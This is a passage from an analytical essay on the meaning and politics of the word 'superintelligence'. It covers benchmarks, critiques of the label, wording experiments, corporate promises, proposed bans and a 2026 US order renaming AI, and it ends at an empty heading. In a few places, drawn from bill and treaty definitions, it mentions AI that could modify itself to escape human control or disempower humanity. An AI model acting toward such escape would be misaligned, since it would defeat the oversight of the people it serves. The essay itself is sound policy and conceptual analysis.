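Suppose the most intelligent human scores 100 on a test in each of four domains, generously assuming that this person is equally good at all four. Abacus and Confidant are two imaginary systems.

| Domain | Most intelligent human | Abacus | Confidant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 100 | 160 | 80 |
| Programming | 100 | 140 | 90 |
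| Law | 100 | 80 | 120 |
| Counselling | 100 | 40 | 130 |

The overall score is the weighted average of the four results. An engineering firm might give mathematics, programming, law and counselling weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. Abacus then scores

0.4 × 160 + 0.3 × 140 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 126,

and Confidant scores 96. A charity that advises families might reverse the weights, which gives Abacus 84 and Confidant 114.

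| Weights | Abacus | Confidant | Which is AI+? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering firm | 126 | 96 | Abacus only |
| Charity | 84 | 114 | Confidant only |
| Equal | 105 | 105 | Both |
| Weakest domain only | 40 | 80 | Neither |

The human scores 100 however we combine the results, so a system counts as AI+ here if it scores above 100. Each of the four possible verdicts is correct under some way of combining the results, even though the systems themselves stay the same. Equal weights aren't neutral, because they depend on how we divide up the domains. If we split mathematics into algebra and geometry and gave all five domains equal weight, Abacus would then have the higher score. With real people, the weights could also change which human we compare the systems with. The most intelligent human might be a mathematician under the firm's weights and a judge under the charity's.

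Suppose a third system, Polymath, scores 110, 105, 120 and 115. It beats the human in every domain, so it is AI+ whatever the weights, as long as none is negative. We still can't say whether it is more intelligent than Abacus, which would beat it by 126 to 111 under the engineering firm's weights. So "more intelligent than any human" could be clear for some systems even if no single scale ranks them all.

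Current models also change rank depending on the task. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported rankings for 23 to 29 November 2026 in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came eighth, but for building the visible parts of websites, Claude Fable 5.2 came first and Gemini 4 Carbon fourth. The rankings come from users' votes in blind comparisons, so they reflect preferences as much as ability, and the two lists used different settings for Claude. Still, someone who mostly builds websites and someone who doesn't could reasonably disagree about which model is better.

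### What benchmarks cannot settle

A benchmark is a poor measure of systems that get almost everything right. A system slightly better than the best human and one vastly better might both score 100 per cent, as a good student and a professor might on a school arithmetic test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) was created because models had already passed 90 per cent on popular older tests, and it was meant to be the final academic test of its kind. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed it among "legacy" evaluations.

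Test-writers can keep adding harder questions only if the answers can be marked. In mathematics a computer can check a proof that no person could have found, and in engineering we can build a bridge and see if it stands. It is much harder to write a test of legal judgement or counselling that only a mind far beyond ours could pass, because the markers would have to recognise an answer better than any they could give. As systems improve, benchmarks will therefore tend to keep measuring their progress for longest in fields where answers are easy to check. A machine's measured lead over humans could then grow rapidly in those fields while we learned almost nothing about its ability in others.

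We also can't safely assume that today's correlations will hold for much more capable systems. These correlations come from language models that have similar designs and training, and whose developers compete on many of the same tests. A system with a different design might have one ability behind everything it does, or many unrelated ones. Even in systems like today's, scores on different skills might diverge if developers ran out of money or training data for some skills before others. Under Epoch's contingent view, that would break the pattern, because only continued effort in every field keeps the scores correlated.

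## What the label leaves out, and what it does to readers

Test results can show a machine's strengths and weaknesses, but most people will never see them. They will hear that a machine is superintelligent and guess the rest. Critics say the word leaves out things these people need to know and encourages false beliefs. Defenders reply that without such a word we might not notice how powerful the machines have become. Both arguments rest partly on claims about how the word affects readers, which experiments can test.

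### Uneven and unreliable abilities

A single word can't convey that a system is much better at some tasks than others. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) call the mistake that may result a "spillover effect". People who see that a system is good at finding patterns in data may assume it is just as good at complicated decisions or ethical judgements, and then follow its advice where they shouldn't.

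The word also doesn't specify how often a system fails. Suppose two systems can both solve the hardest problems in every field, given enough attempts. One gets 5 per cent of its steps wrong and the other 0.01 per cent. In a 100-step job where errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result, the first system will succeed about 0.6 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰) and the second about 99 per cent (0.9999¹⁰⁰). A hospital choosing a system to run its pharmacy would need to know each system's error rate.

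This objection has little force if people use the word strictly. A machine that met Yudkowsky's definition might be further ahead of us in some fields than in others, but we wouldn't do better in any of them. A machine that ruined 99 per cent of its jobs wouldn't outperform a competent pharmacist, so it wouldn't meet the definition. The loss is serious when people use the word loosely, as US agencies do now that they must apply it to all AI. The digital ethics lecturer Simon Coghlan says this usage "exaggerates the current capacities of AI", according to The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?*.

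### The people and equipment behind a performance

Calling a person intelligent gives that person the credit, so calling a machine intelligent may make us forget the people who built it. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* makes this point about responsibility. Saying that a system "decided" to refuse someone a loan makes it less clear who is responsible than saying that a company tested and deployed a model with known limitations. Such language may also distract us from asking where the company got its data and how it makes money.

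The linguist Emily Bender, one of Inie's co-authors, is more concerned with workers. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), she lists "ghost work" among the ways the AI business dehumanises people. Ghost work is labour that users never see, such as labelling thousands of pictures so a program can learn from them. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna criticise the industry at greater length in their 2025 book *The AI Con*.

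The software around a model also matters, even to someone who cares only about performance. GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles depended heavily on that software, so calling the model superhuman at them credits it with what the two do together.

Every short name leaves something out. "Surgeon" leaves out the nurses and the people who sterilise the instruments, but nobody imagines that surgeons work alone, because most of us know roughly how a hospital works. Few of us know how a company builds an AI system, so we are less likely to fill in what the name leaves out. It is hard to tell by argument whether the word "intelligence" makes this worse. The word "autopilot" also leaves out the people responsible for the aircraft, for example, yet people still blame the airline when a plane crashes.

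### Whether "intelligence" is a compliment

Philosophers call "courageous" a thick concept because it describes and evaluates at once. Calling a firefighter courageous describes how she faces danger and praises her for it. In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue that intelligence is a thick concept too. To call behaviour intelligent, we have to judge it good in some way. So anyone who defines or measures intelligence has to decide what counts as good, and people with different values may decide differently.

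Their examples come from definitions of AGI:

- OpenAI's charter defines it as outperforming humans at most "economically valuable work", which implies that other work matters less.
- Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks without explaining why, although it seems no harder to test those than mental ones.
- Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should have to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee.

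A brilliant legal adviser with no body might pass the first test but would certainly fail the third. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence has the same difficulty, because someone has to decide which domains count as "domains of interest".

Müller and Cannon drew attention to the choice between instrumental and general intelligence, which also depends on values. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think this choice could affect what engineers build, since a developer who wants only instrumental intelligence has no reason to make a machine that can object to its instructions.

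They accept that definitions depend on values, but they object when writers present their choices as purely technical. Morris and colleagues, for instance, modelled their levels of AGI on the car industry's levels of driving automation. Critics of the driving scale say its vocabulary looks neutral but promotes one idea of the future of transport, in which experts plan and everyone's car drives itself.

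The argument is sound, but it doesn't make intelligence unmeasurable. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give health as another thick concept. People who disagree about what health includes can still agree that a patient who has recovered from pneumonia is healthier than before. Similarly, if a machine beat us on every list of abilities that anyone seriously proposed, we wouldn't need to agree on the list to call the machine more intelligent. The choice of values matters for machines that are ahead on some lists and behind on others.

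The praise in "intelligent" is also limited. We can call a fraudster highly intelligent without approving of him, and many writers who use "superintelligence" are warning about it. "Super" may add to the praise, though, because in everyday English it also means "excellent". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the US order of September 2026 says the new name better captures the technology's "promise". This suggests that at least the order's drafters heard the word as a compliment.

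In a 2020 paper that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite, the philosopher Stephen Cave describes how people used claims about intelligence to justify colonial rule, scientific racism and men's power over women. He suggests that this history also affects how we think about machines. If people have long claimed the right to rule others because they were more intelligent, they will easily imagine a more intelligent machine ruling them.

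A word's history doesn't settle what it means now, and the usual argument that superintelligence is dangerous assumes only that a machine could take control, not that it would have a right to. But Cave's history does draw attention to a bad inference. Someone who has absorbed the idea that the most intelligent should be in charge may conclude that a superintelligent machine should make our decisions, even though outstanding performance doesn't guarantee good aims.

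### The human abilities that "superhuman" leaves out

In 2024 the philosopher Shannon Vallor objected to calling machines "superhuman" because they do tasks better than people. Using the word this way implies that being human consists of doing tasks. Suppose a father reads his daughter a story every night. A machine might read it more fluently and do better voices, but she might still want her father, because she values his being there and caring whether she enjoys it. It would be strange to say that the machine had surpassed him as a father, or was on the way to doing so.

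Vallor's objection applies less directly to "superintelligence" than to "superhuman AI", because "superintelligence" names the ability in which the AI exceeds people. We likewise call a crane superhumanly strong, which names the ability, and nobody thinks less of people because a crane is stronger. Most definitions of superintelligence also cover only cognitive performance, not love or loyalty.

Bostrom's 1998 definition is an exception, because it covers social skills and wisdom. A writer who relies on it needs evidence that the machine surpasses us in some of the qualities that make people good parents and friends.

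### McDermott's warning

AI researchers have worried about their own vocabulary for half a century. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott, who later criticised Chalmers's argument, complained about it as an insider proud of the field's willingness to explore weird ideas. Programmers at the time liked to give parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". In a passage that *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, McDermott says that a researcher who does this is assuming what he needs to prove, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott says the researcher should instead call the code "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it understands something.

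We can test the label "superintelligence" by replacing it with a meaningless one. Suppose a company calls its new model superintelligent and publishes its test results. We could rename the model G0034 and show the results to someone who hasn't heard of it. If that person wouldn't conclude that G0034 outperforms people at nearly everything, the company hasn't justified the label. Chalmers's term "AI++" is already similar to "G0034", because it suggests very little to anyone who hasn't read the definition.

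McDermott objected to naming a program after an ability before showing that the program has it. Philosophers who discuss a hypothetical superintelligence don't do this, because they stipulate that it has the ability. The danger arises when someone applies the word to a real machine.

Some critics would replace much more of the vocabulary. Inie and colleagues write "probabilistic automation" where others write "AI". They also mention Emily Tucker, the director of a privacy centre at Georgetown Law, who announced in 2022 that she would stop using "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", partly because the terms would lead the public to overestimate the systems. Tech Policy Press' *We need to talk about how we talk about AI* says that more accurate wording may feel awkward at first, but that an odd phrase can become normal because we learn how to speak from one another.

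### What we might lose by avoiding the word

A modest name can also mislead people. "Probabilistic automation" describes a spam filter well, but someone who heard it applied to a machine that could outdo every living scientist would greatly underestimate what it could do.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the concept of intelligence on these grounds in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, which accompanies their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Over the past thirty years, they say, humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees have won none. They argue that this reflects a real difference that has to do with our brains, and that a label for it is useful even though we don't fully understand it. They compare it to fire, which people made long before they understood combustion, and which burns people whether or not they know any chemistry.

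Yudkowsky and Soares adopt a functional account and, like Chalmers, stress effects. They argue that an AI that did world-class research thousands of times faster than the best scientists would change the world enormously, whether or not we called it truly intelligent.

The comparison with chimpanzees is a good reason to believe that "intelligence" refers to something real, but a weaker reason to think that it belongs to individuals. Chemists who win Nobel Prizes depend on colleagues, laboratories and centuries of published work, and a person who grew up alone in a forest wouldn't win one. But a chimpanzee raised among chemists wouldn't win one either, so surroundings can't explain the whole difference.

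The example also doesn't favour "superintelligence" over a phrase such as "far better than any human at nearly every cognitive task", which would describe a similar gap. If a machine will be just as dangerous whatever we call it, the name matters only because of how people respond. Officials might ignore a report about "probabilistic automation" but act on one about "superintelligence", and then the word would be worth using even if it caused some false beliefs. Or they might dismiss the report about "superintelligence" as science fiction.

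### Experiments that changed only the name

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested ten names for systems that make or support decisions. They gave each of 397 people, most of them British, one name and no description of the system, then asked them to rate whatever they took the name to refer to. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings the names explained.

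| What people rated | Variation explained by the name |
|---|---|
| How familiar it is | 44% |
| How easily they can picture it | 36% |
| How capable it is and how much potential it has | 18% |
| How far people can control it | 14% |
| How human-like it is | 14% |
| How complex it is | 11% |

People thought "artificial intelligence" was more capable than "machine learning", "an algorithm" or "an automated system", and more human-like than most of the alternatives. This doesn't show that the name misled them. They had only the names to go on, so they could reasonably assume that different names referred to different things, and computers really are more familiar than sophisticated statistical models.

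The same people then rated, on a five-point scale, how well the system would do 13 tasks compared with a human. The name made no significant difference to these ratings. The biggest gap between "artificial intelligence" and another name was 0.14 of a point, while ratings differed by up to 1.8 points between tasks. People trusted machines to forecast the weather but doubted that they could diagnose mental illness. The margins of error are wide enough to allow a true effect of about 0.4 of a point, so the names may have had some influence.

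Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison may have hidden an effect, because it encouraged people to think of every system simply as "not a human". That is a reason not to assume that "superintelligence" would have equally little effect. Unlike any of the ten names, it implies that a machine is better than people.

In a second experiment, 622 people read about a human manager or a system that either assigned a worker maintenance jobs in a factory or assessed his calls at a customer service centre. The system had one of six names, including "an algorithm" and "artificial intelligence". Overall, people trusted the system more and thought it fairer when it was called "an algorithm" or "a sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". But of the six names, "a sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for assessing calls and the worst for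 assigning maintenance. On a longer set of questions about whether the procedures were just, the names made no difference.

A name with a clear effect in one setting may have the opposite effect in another, and sometimes a name has no effect. *Appendix C* from GovAI, a research centre that studies AI governance, reports that people gave similar answers about the need for careful management whether the question referred to "AI", "robots" or both.

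### Experiments that changed the description

Other researchers have varied a system's description instead of its name. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The adjective didn't significantly change what people thought about three specific scenarios, but those who had read about "trustworthy" AI expected it to be easier to use and rated it as more benevolent. This isn't surprising, since "trustworthy" comes close to meaning "well-intentioned", but it shows that a label can make a machine's aims seem better without any evidence about them.

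Inie and colleagues wrote two descriptions for each of 16 imaginary products. One used human-like terms, such as "knows" or "decides", and the other avoided them. They showed pairs of similar products, one described each way, to 954 people and asked which product they would trust more for their own use or which would give better results. For personal use, people chose the human-like description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, so the human-like share was 51 per cent, not significantly different from an even split.

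Words about thinking at first seemed to be an exception. In the first study, people preferred descriptions that used them 56.5 per cent of the time for personal use. Inie and colleagues then described the same products with different kinds of human-like language. The preference for words about thinking disappeared (49.8 per cent), while the recommendation systems and personal assistants that had done well with them still did well with words about acting, such as "collect" and "choose". The earlier preference seems to have depended more on the products than on the words.

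Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a more thorough test. In the main part of the experiment, 718 Americans answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Only half the texts used human-like language. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands "how they think", while the other said "the mechanisms behind them".

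Hou and colleagues compared the changes in people's answers using Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. A Bayes factor can support the hypothesis that wording has no effect, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to reject it. The results favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including how people divided the blame for harm between the user, the developer and the AI system. The result for the other measure, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

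That is the best evidence so far against the Brookings argument about responsibility. It isn't decisive, because people read the texts only once, and years of hearing that machines "decide" things might change their views. The questions also didn't cover ghost work or where companies get their data.

Another 97 people read articles warning of disaster from AI. Afterwards they thought much worse of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change). They also had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of about 37), though that result is less secure because the questions about testing changed after the reading. So opinions could shift in a single session, but the texts' claims seem to have mattered more than how human-like the language was.

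Hou and colleagues' study doesn't show that "superintelligence" is harmless, because its two versions made the same claims about the same systems. Changing "a large language model" to "a superintelligence" makes a new claim about how capable the system is, and readers may respond to it as they did to the warnings.

### Polls about AI beyond human level

Pollsters who ask about such systems usually explain what they mean. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so its choice of questions deserves some caution. Sixty-four per cent said that "superhuman AI" should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Fifty-seven per cent said the same of "expert-level AI".

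The seven-point gap suggests that people are somewhat more wary of more capable machines. It can't show what "superhuman" adds, because participants first read a description of each level and may have been responding entirely to that. The website Clearer Thinking likewise defined "superintelligence" in an October 2025 study of people's concerns about AI, as AI that outperforms humans "in essentially all domains". To isolate the effect of the word, a pollster would have to give one group the definition with the word and another the definition alone.

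Readers may also picture different things when a term is undefined. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the polling newsletter Second Raven asked 500 US adults whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Fifty per cent agreed and 20 per cent disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most had thought of chatbots, but others had pictured fitness trackers, search engines or something futuristic.

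Their answers also depended on whose interests they had considered. Among those who thought only about effects on individuals, 62 per cent said the benefits were greater and 10 per cent disagreed. Among those who also considered society, 31 per cent agreed and 39 per cent disagreed. Second Raven goes too far in saying that what people were thinking about entirely determined the outcome, because people who already distrust AI may be more inclined to bring up its effects on society.

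If people picture such different things when they hear "AI", they probably differ at least as much over "superintelligence", which few have had a chance to use. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) recommends that researchers give participants different definitions of AI to see how their attitudes change.

### The renamed census question

None of the experiments described here tested the word "superintelligence". The US Census Bureau came closest, unintentionally, when it reworded a question it regularly asks businesses. After the September order, it began asking whether they use "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, with a note that this was "formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI". IBTimes UK reports the results.

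| Answer | Previous survey | 19 October to 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% |
| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% |

The share of businesses that didn't know rose by almost half. If many businesses had taken the new term to mean a machine far beyond human ability, we would expect the number saying yes to fall sharply, but it hardly fell. Perhaps they learned what they needed to know from the note. Uncertainty may have risen because the new name confused people who would otherwise have said no.

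This is weak evidence, because the bureau didn't assign the two wordings at random. The data files don't show when the new wording began, and something else may have changed between the surveys. And because the question was about what businesses use, the answers can't show what anyone thinks a "Super Intelligence" can do.

### Which losses remain untested

| Alleged loss | Closest evidence | What we still don't know |
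|---|---|---|
| The word hides uneven abilities | A name can change how capable a system seems, but Langer and colleagues found no clear effect on comparisons with humans | Whether "superintelligent" makes people expect success in fields where nobody has tested the machine |
| It hides unreliability | None of these studies measured this | How often people expect a "superintelligent" machine to fail |
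| It hides the people and companies responsible | Human-like wording had little immediate effect on blame | Whether people think less about workers, data and profits |
| It praises the machine | "Trustworthy" made AI seem more benevolent | Whether "super" has a similar effect |
| It devalues other human abilities | Human-like wording had little effect on whether people expected AI to replace human interaction | Whether people come to value those abilities less |
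| It misleads researchers | None, since these studies used members of the public | Whether a name changes how experts judge their own systems |
| Avoiding it hides a real danger | Explicit warnings changed people's views | Whether a warning works better with the word than without it |

A fairly simple experiment could fill the first gap. Researchers would give everyone the same accurate list of a system's test results, but call the system "a superintelligence" for one group, "AI++" for another and "G0034" for a third, and give it no name for a fourth. Everyone would predict how the system would do at tasks that weren't on the list, and the researchers would run it on those tasks to see which group's predictions were most accurate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small difference between two groups (a fifth of a standard deviation), they would need about 390 people in each group,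 or roughly 1,600 in total.

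## How companies, campaigners and governments use the word

For decades, most people who wrote about superintelligence were researchers and novelists describing hypothetical machines. Since 2023, companies have promised to build it and campaigners have asked governments to ban it. The US government now uses almost the same word for every AI system, including older ones.

### What companies have promised

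OpenAI came fairly close to the research definitions. In "Governance of superintelligence", a May 2023 post, its leaders described superintelligence as future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. That gives a standard of comparison, a range of domains and a rough amount of output. But it was a forecast, and they didn't say that a system that fulfilled it would be superintelligent.

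Ilya Sutskever, one of the three people who signed that post, co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The founders announced that superintelligence was within reach and that a safe version would be their only product, but they didn't define the term. Investors gave them $1 billion within three months. A laboratory at the start of its research may not be able to describe the result precisely, but without any threshold, outsiders can't tell how close the company is to reaching its goal.

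Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has defined the word but hasn't kept to his definition. He spent most of Meta's July 2025 earnings call on superintelligence, according to Tech Brew (2025), and defined it there as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way, which is as broad as Good's 1965 definition. His open letter of the same day, "Personal Superintelligence", gave no threshold for what counts as superintelligence and described something more like a very good assistant, which would help people reach their goals and be better friends.

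By 2026 "superintelligence" largely meant an assistant rather than a machine that surpasses us in every way. South (2026) reports in *Meta's CEO Just Promised Superintelligence. He Thinks Everyone Will Have It* that Zuckerberg opened an earnings call by saying Meta was on track to deliver personal superintelligence "to billions of people". In late October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*, he called Muse, Meta's AI assistant, "how we bring personal superintelligence to everyone". He may have been describing an aim, but if he meant the Muse that people could already use, the word meant much less than it had on the 2025 call.

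The adjective "personal" also changes the subject from how capable the AI is to who controls it. *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* (Mion, 2026) describes Zuckerberg's argument that AI power concentrated in a few hands threatens individuals. That worry is reasonable, but it could apply to AI at any level of capability.

In June 2025 Microsoft applied the word to medicine in "The Path to Medical Superintelligence", which described a system that had correctly diagnosed up to 85.5 per cent of 304 difficult cases from a medical journal. Twenty-one doctors averaged 20 per cent, but they had to work without colleagues, reference books or software, so the gap would probably be smaller in a hospital.

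That November, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted that medical superintelligence would arrive soon. He described it as expert-level performance across the full range of diagnosis and very good planning in real clinics. Such a machine would have broader expertise than any single doctor, but it would only need to match human experts in each specialty. Sotos would use the word "savant" for a machine that far surpassed doctors but nobody else.

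The same essay introduced "humanist superintelligence", which Suleyman described as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He wanted it to operate within limits and to tend towards particular domains. The research definitions, by contrast, require breadth but not good aims. Suleyman was setting a goal for designers, and it seems a good one, though performance tests couldn't show that a machine had met it.

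### What a ban would cover

A company can sell a product without defining superintelligence, but a law has to make clear what people may not build.

The best-known demand for a ban is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025. The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. An introduction above the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

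This definition is close to Bostrom's from 2014, and it makes clear that the signatories weren't trying to stop ordinary AI. But the ban would be hard to enforce as written, because it applies to development, and nobody can test whether a system meets the definition until it has been built.

In September 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It defines an "artificial superintelligence" as a system that can pursue broad objectives on its own for long periods, can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, and has the potential to modify itself in ways that might escape human control. "Match or exceed" is a much weaker requirement than "greatly exceed", so an independent, self-modifying system no more intelligent than humans might qualify.

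The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems and work out options, which could include nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The definition wouldn't ban anything by itself.

The House bill of September 2026, whose sponsor wants a ban on superintelligence, also defines the term to include any AI that could destroy or disempower humanity, whatever else it can do. A program that was very good at designing viruses but had no other abilities might therefore legally be an artificial superintelligence. This definition suits a bill meant to prevent catastrophe, but it makes the term mean something like "catastrophically dangerous AI".

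The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty in 2025 that also defines superintelligence by its ability to destroy humanity. The definition explains the treaty's purpose, but the restrictions are based on computing power. Inspectors can count chips and operations before training begins, but they can't measure the intelligence of a model that doesn't exist yet. Countries would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is less than a tenth of common estimates for GPT-4, a model from 2023. This limit would apply to many models that nobody considers superintelligent.

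### The order of 29 September 2026

President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States should replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints in full.

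The order's first section states that today's technologies "far exceed" what people envisaged when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use seventy years ago. It says the most advanced systems amplify human ingenuity in science, medicine and nearly every other field, as well as imitating or automating parts of human intelligence. It concludes that federal terminology should reflect what these systems can do and the opportunities they create.

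Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other documents that aren't statutes. The executive branch also now has a policy that it "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms in any applicable setting. It isn't obvious how an official would follow that policy when answering a letter that asks about AI.

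The instruction applies only as far as the law permits, and agencies don't have to change earlier regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or other historical documents. Acts of Congress also keep the old term, because a president can't rewrite them by order.

For now, "Super Intelligence" means what an existing federal statute defines as "artificial intelligence". *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley published on Mondaq, summarises that definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. The definition doesn't mention human performance. A spam filter plausibly meets it, since it predicts which messages are junk and decides where to put them.

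The table compares this with the other definitions, using Faculty, the imaginary system of 50,000 fast expert copies.

| Use of the word | What it requires | Does Faculty qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Better than experts in most domains, with the output of a very large company | Probably, since it can do the work of five million specialists |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Not stated | Nobody can tell |
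| Meta, July 2025 call | Better than humans in every way | No, it is only average at comforting people |
| Microsoft, medical | Expert-level diagnosis in all of medicine, and good clinical planning | Probably |
| Microsoft, humanist | Very advanced, and always in the service of people | Unclear, because that depends on its aims |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Significantly better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Only if speed counts |
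| Senate bill, 2025 | Independent, at least as good as humans in most domains, and potentially able to escape control by modifying itself | Unclear, since good results don't show whether it could modify itself |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | Able to destroy humanity | Unclear, because that also depends on our defences |
| House bill, 2026 | Better than humans in most fields, or able to destroy or disempower humanity | Yes if speed counts, and otherwise unclear |
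| US order, 2026 | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human objectives | Yes |

The spam filter qualifies only under the order, unless Safe Superintelligence has a very low standard in mind.

This definition was meant to be temporary. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a statutory definition that reflects the capabilities in the order's first section. He also had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing legal definition of AI, and suggest any changes to other statutes and any further presidential action.

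This was a difficult assignment. If Kratsios kept the definition broad, it would still include spam filters, which lack the capabilities that supposedly justify the name. If he limited it to the most advanced systems, agencies would need another term for the rest, most obviously "artificial intelligence".

The 60 days ended on 28 November. No proposed definition seems to have become public by 3 December. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order requires him to submit his proposal to the president, not to publish it.

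### The distinction that disappears

The order gives "artificial intelligence" and "Super Intelligence" the same meaning, but one of its own sentences contrasts them. It describes the growing capabilities of current systems as representing "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". Here "artificial intelligence" means something ordinary that the best systems have surpassed. Replacing it with "Super Intelligence", as the order requires agencies to do, removes the contrast.

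This usage removes the distinction between AI in general and AI far beyond human ability. Suppose a federal official has to brief a senator on the campaigners' proposed ban. If she writes that they want to prohibit the development of Super Intelligence, the senator may think they want to ban all AI, including spam filters. She can still explain what they mean, but she needs a longer phrase where one word used to be enough.

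Trump himself seems to have needed the distinction. At a rally in Arizona in mid-October, he said the technology needed watching because it could become "too super", according to *Трамп высказался об использовании термина «сверхинтеллект»* in the Kazakh newspaper Kazpravda. Once all AI is called "super", a speaker who wants to warn about the most powerful kind needs a stronger term.

The new term is officially two words with capitals, while researchers usually write one word without them. Careful readers can see the difference, but listeners can't hear it, and some journalists drop it. *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*, from Ukraine's UA.News, gives the American term as one word in its headline. *Трамп поручил сделать термин «сверхинтеллект» обязательным* (2026), from Russia's Vedomosti, translates it in two different ways, each as a single word.

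### The case for the new name

Supporters have a point about "artificial". The word can mean "made by people", as in an artificial lake, or "fake", as in artificial flowers. The philosopher John Haugeland suggested in the 1980s that "synthetic intelligence" might be a better name for what AI researchers were trying to build, because a synthetic diamond is a real diamond, unlike an imitation one. Trump expressed a similar thought when he previewed the order. "It's not artificial", he said. "It's very powerful."

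But this argument supports dropping "artificial", not adding "super". Haugeland's term would address the complaint without implying anything about how capable the machines are, and it would keep the abbreviation SI.

The argument from progress is that a name from the 1950s undersells machines that do far more than their inventors imagined. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which accompanied the order, also presents the change as a break with the idea that AI simply imitates human intelligence. Progress has been fast, but the argument concerns the strongest systems, so it doesn't justify a new name for all AI systems.

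A defender could answer that the field has always had an ambitious name. The researchers who chose "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s had programs that could do very little, and McDermott complained about wishful names in 1976. If that name was acceptable then, perhaps "Super Intelligence" is acceptable now. This is a fair reply to anyone who objects to all names that overstate what the technology can do. But the founders of AI weren't taking a term that others already used for something else, whereas Trump is using an existing term of art, as Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'*.

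The White House has also defended the name as aspirational. Its spokesperson Liz Huston said the government should use a name that reflects "the full promise and opportunities" of the technology, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts criticise the term as more aspirational than accurate. A promise is about the future, so Huston's defence seems to imply that the word doesn't yet describe every system it covers.

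Politics probably also played a part. The Hindustan Times says the renaming is meant to improve public perceptions of AI, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of people preferred stricter guardrails and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. If that is the aim, the name could backfire, since most people in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey wanted to stop or delay "superhuman AI". The wording experiments also give little reason to expect a new name alone to change many minds.

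Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, groups the order with Trump's renaming of a gulf and a lake. The comparison is only partly right, because "Super Intelligence" uses words that already describe something, while renaming the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America made no claim about its physical features. People who hear "Super Intelligence" may reasonably believe they have learned how capable the technology is.

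### How agencies responded

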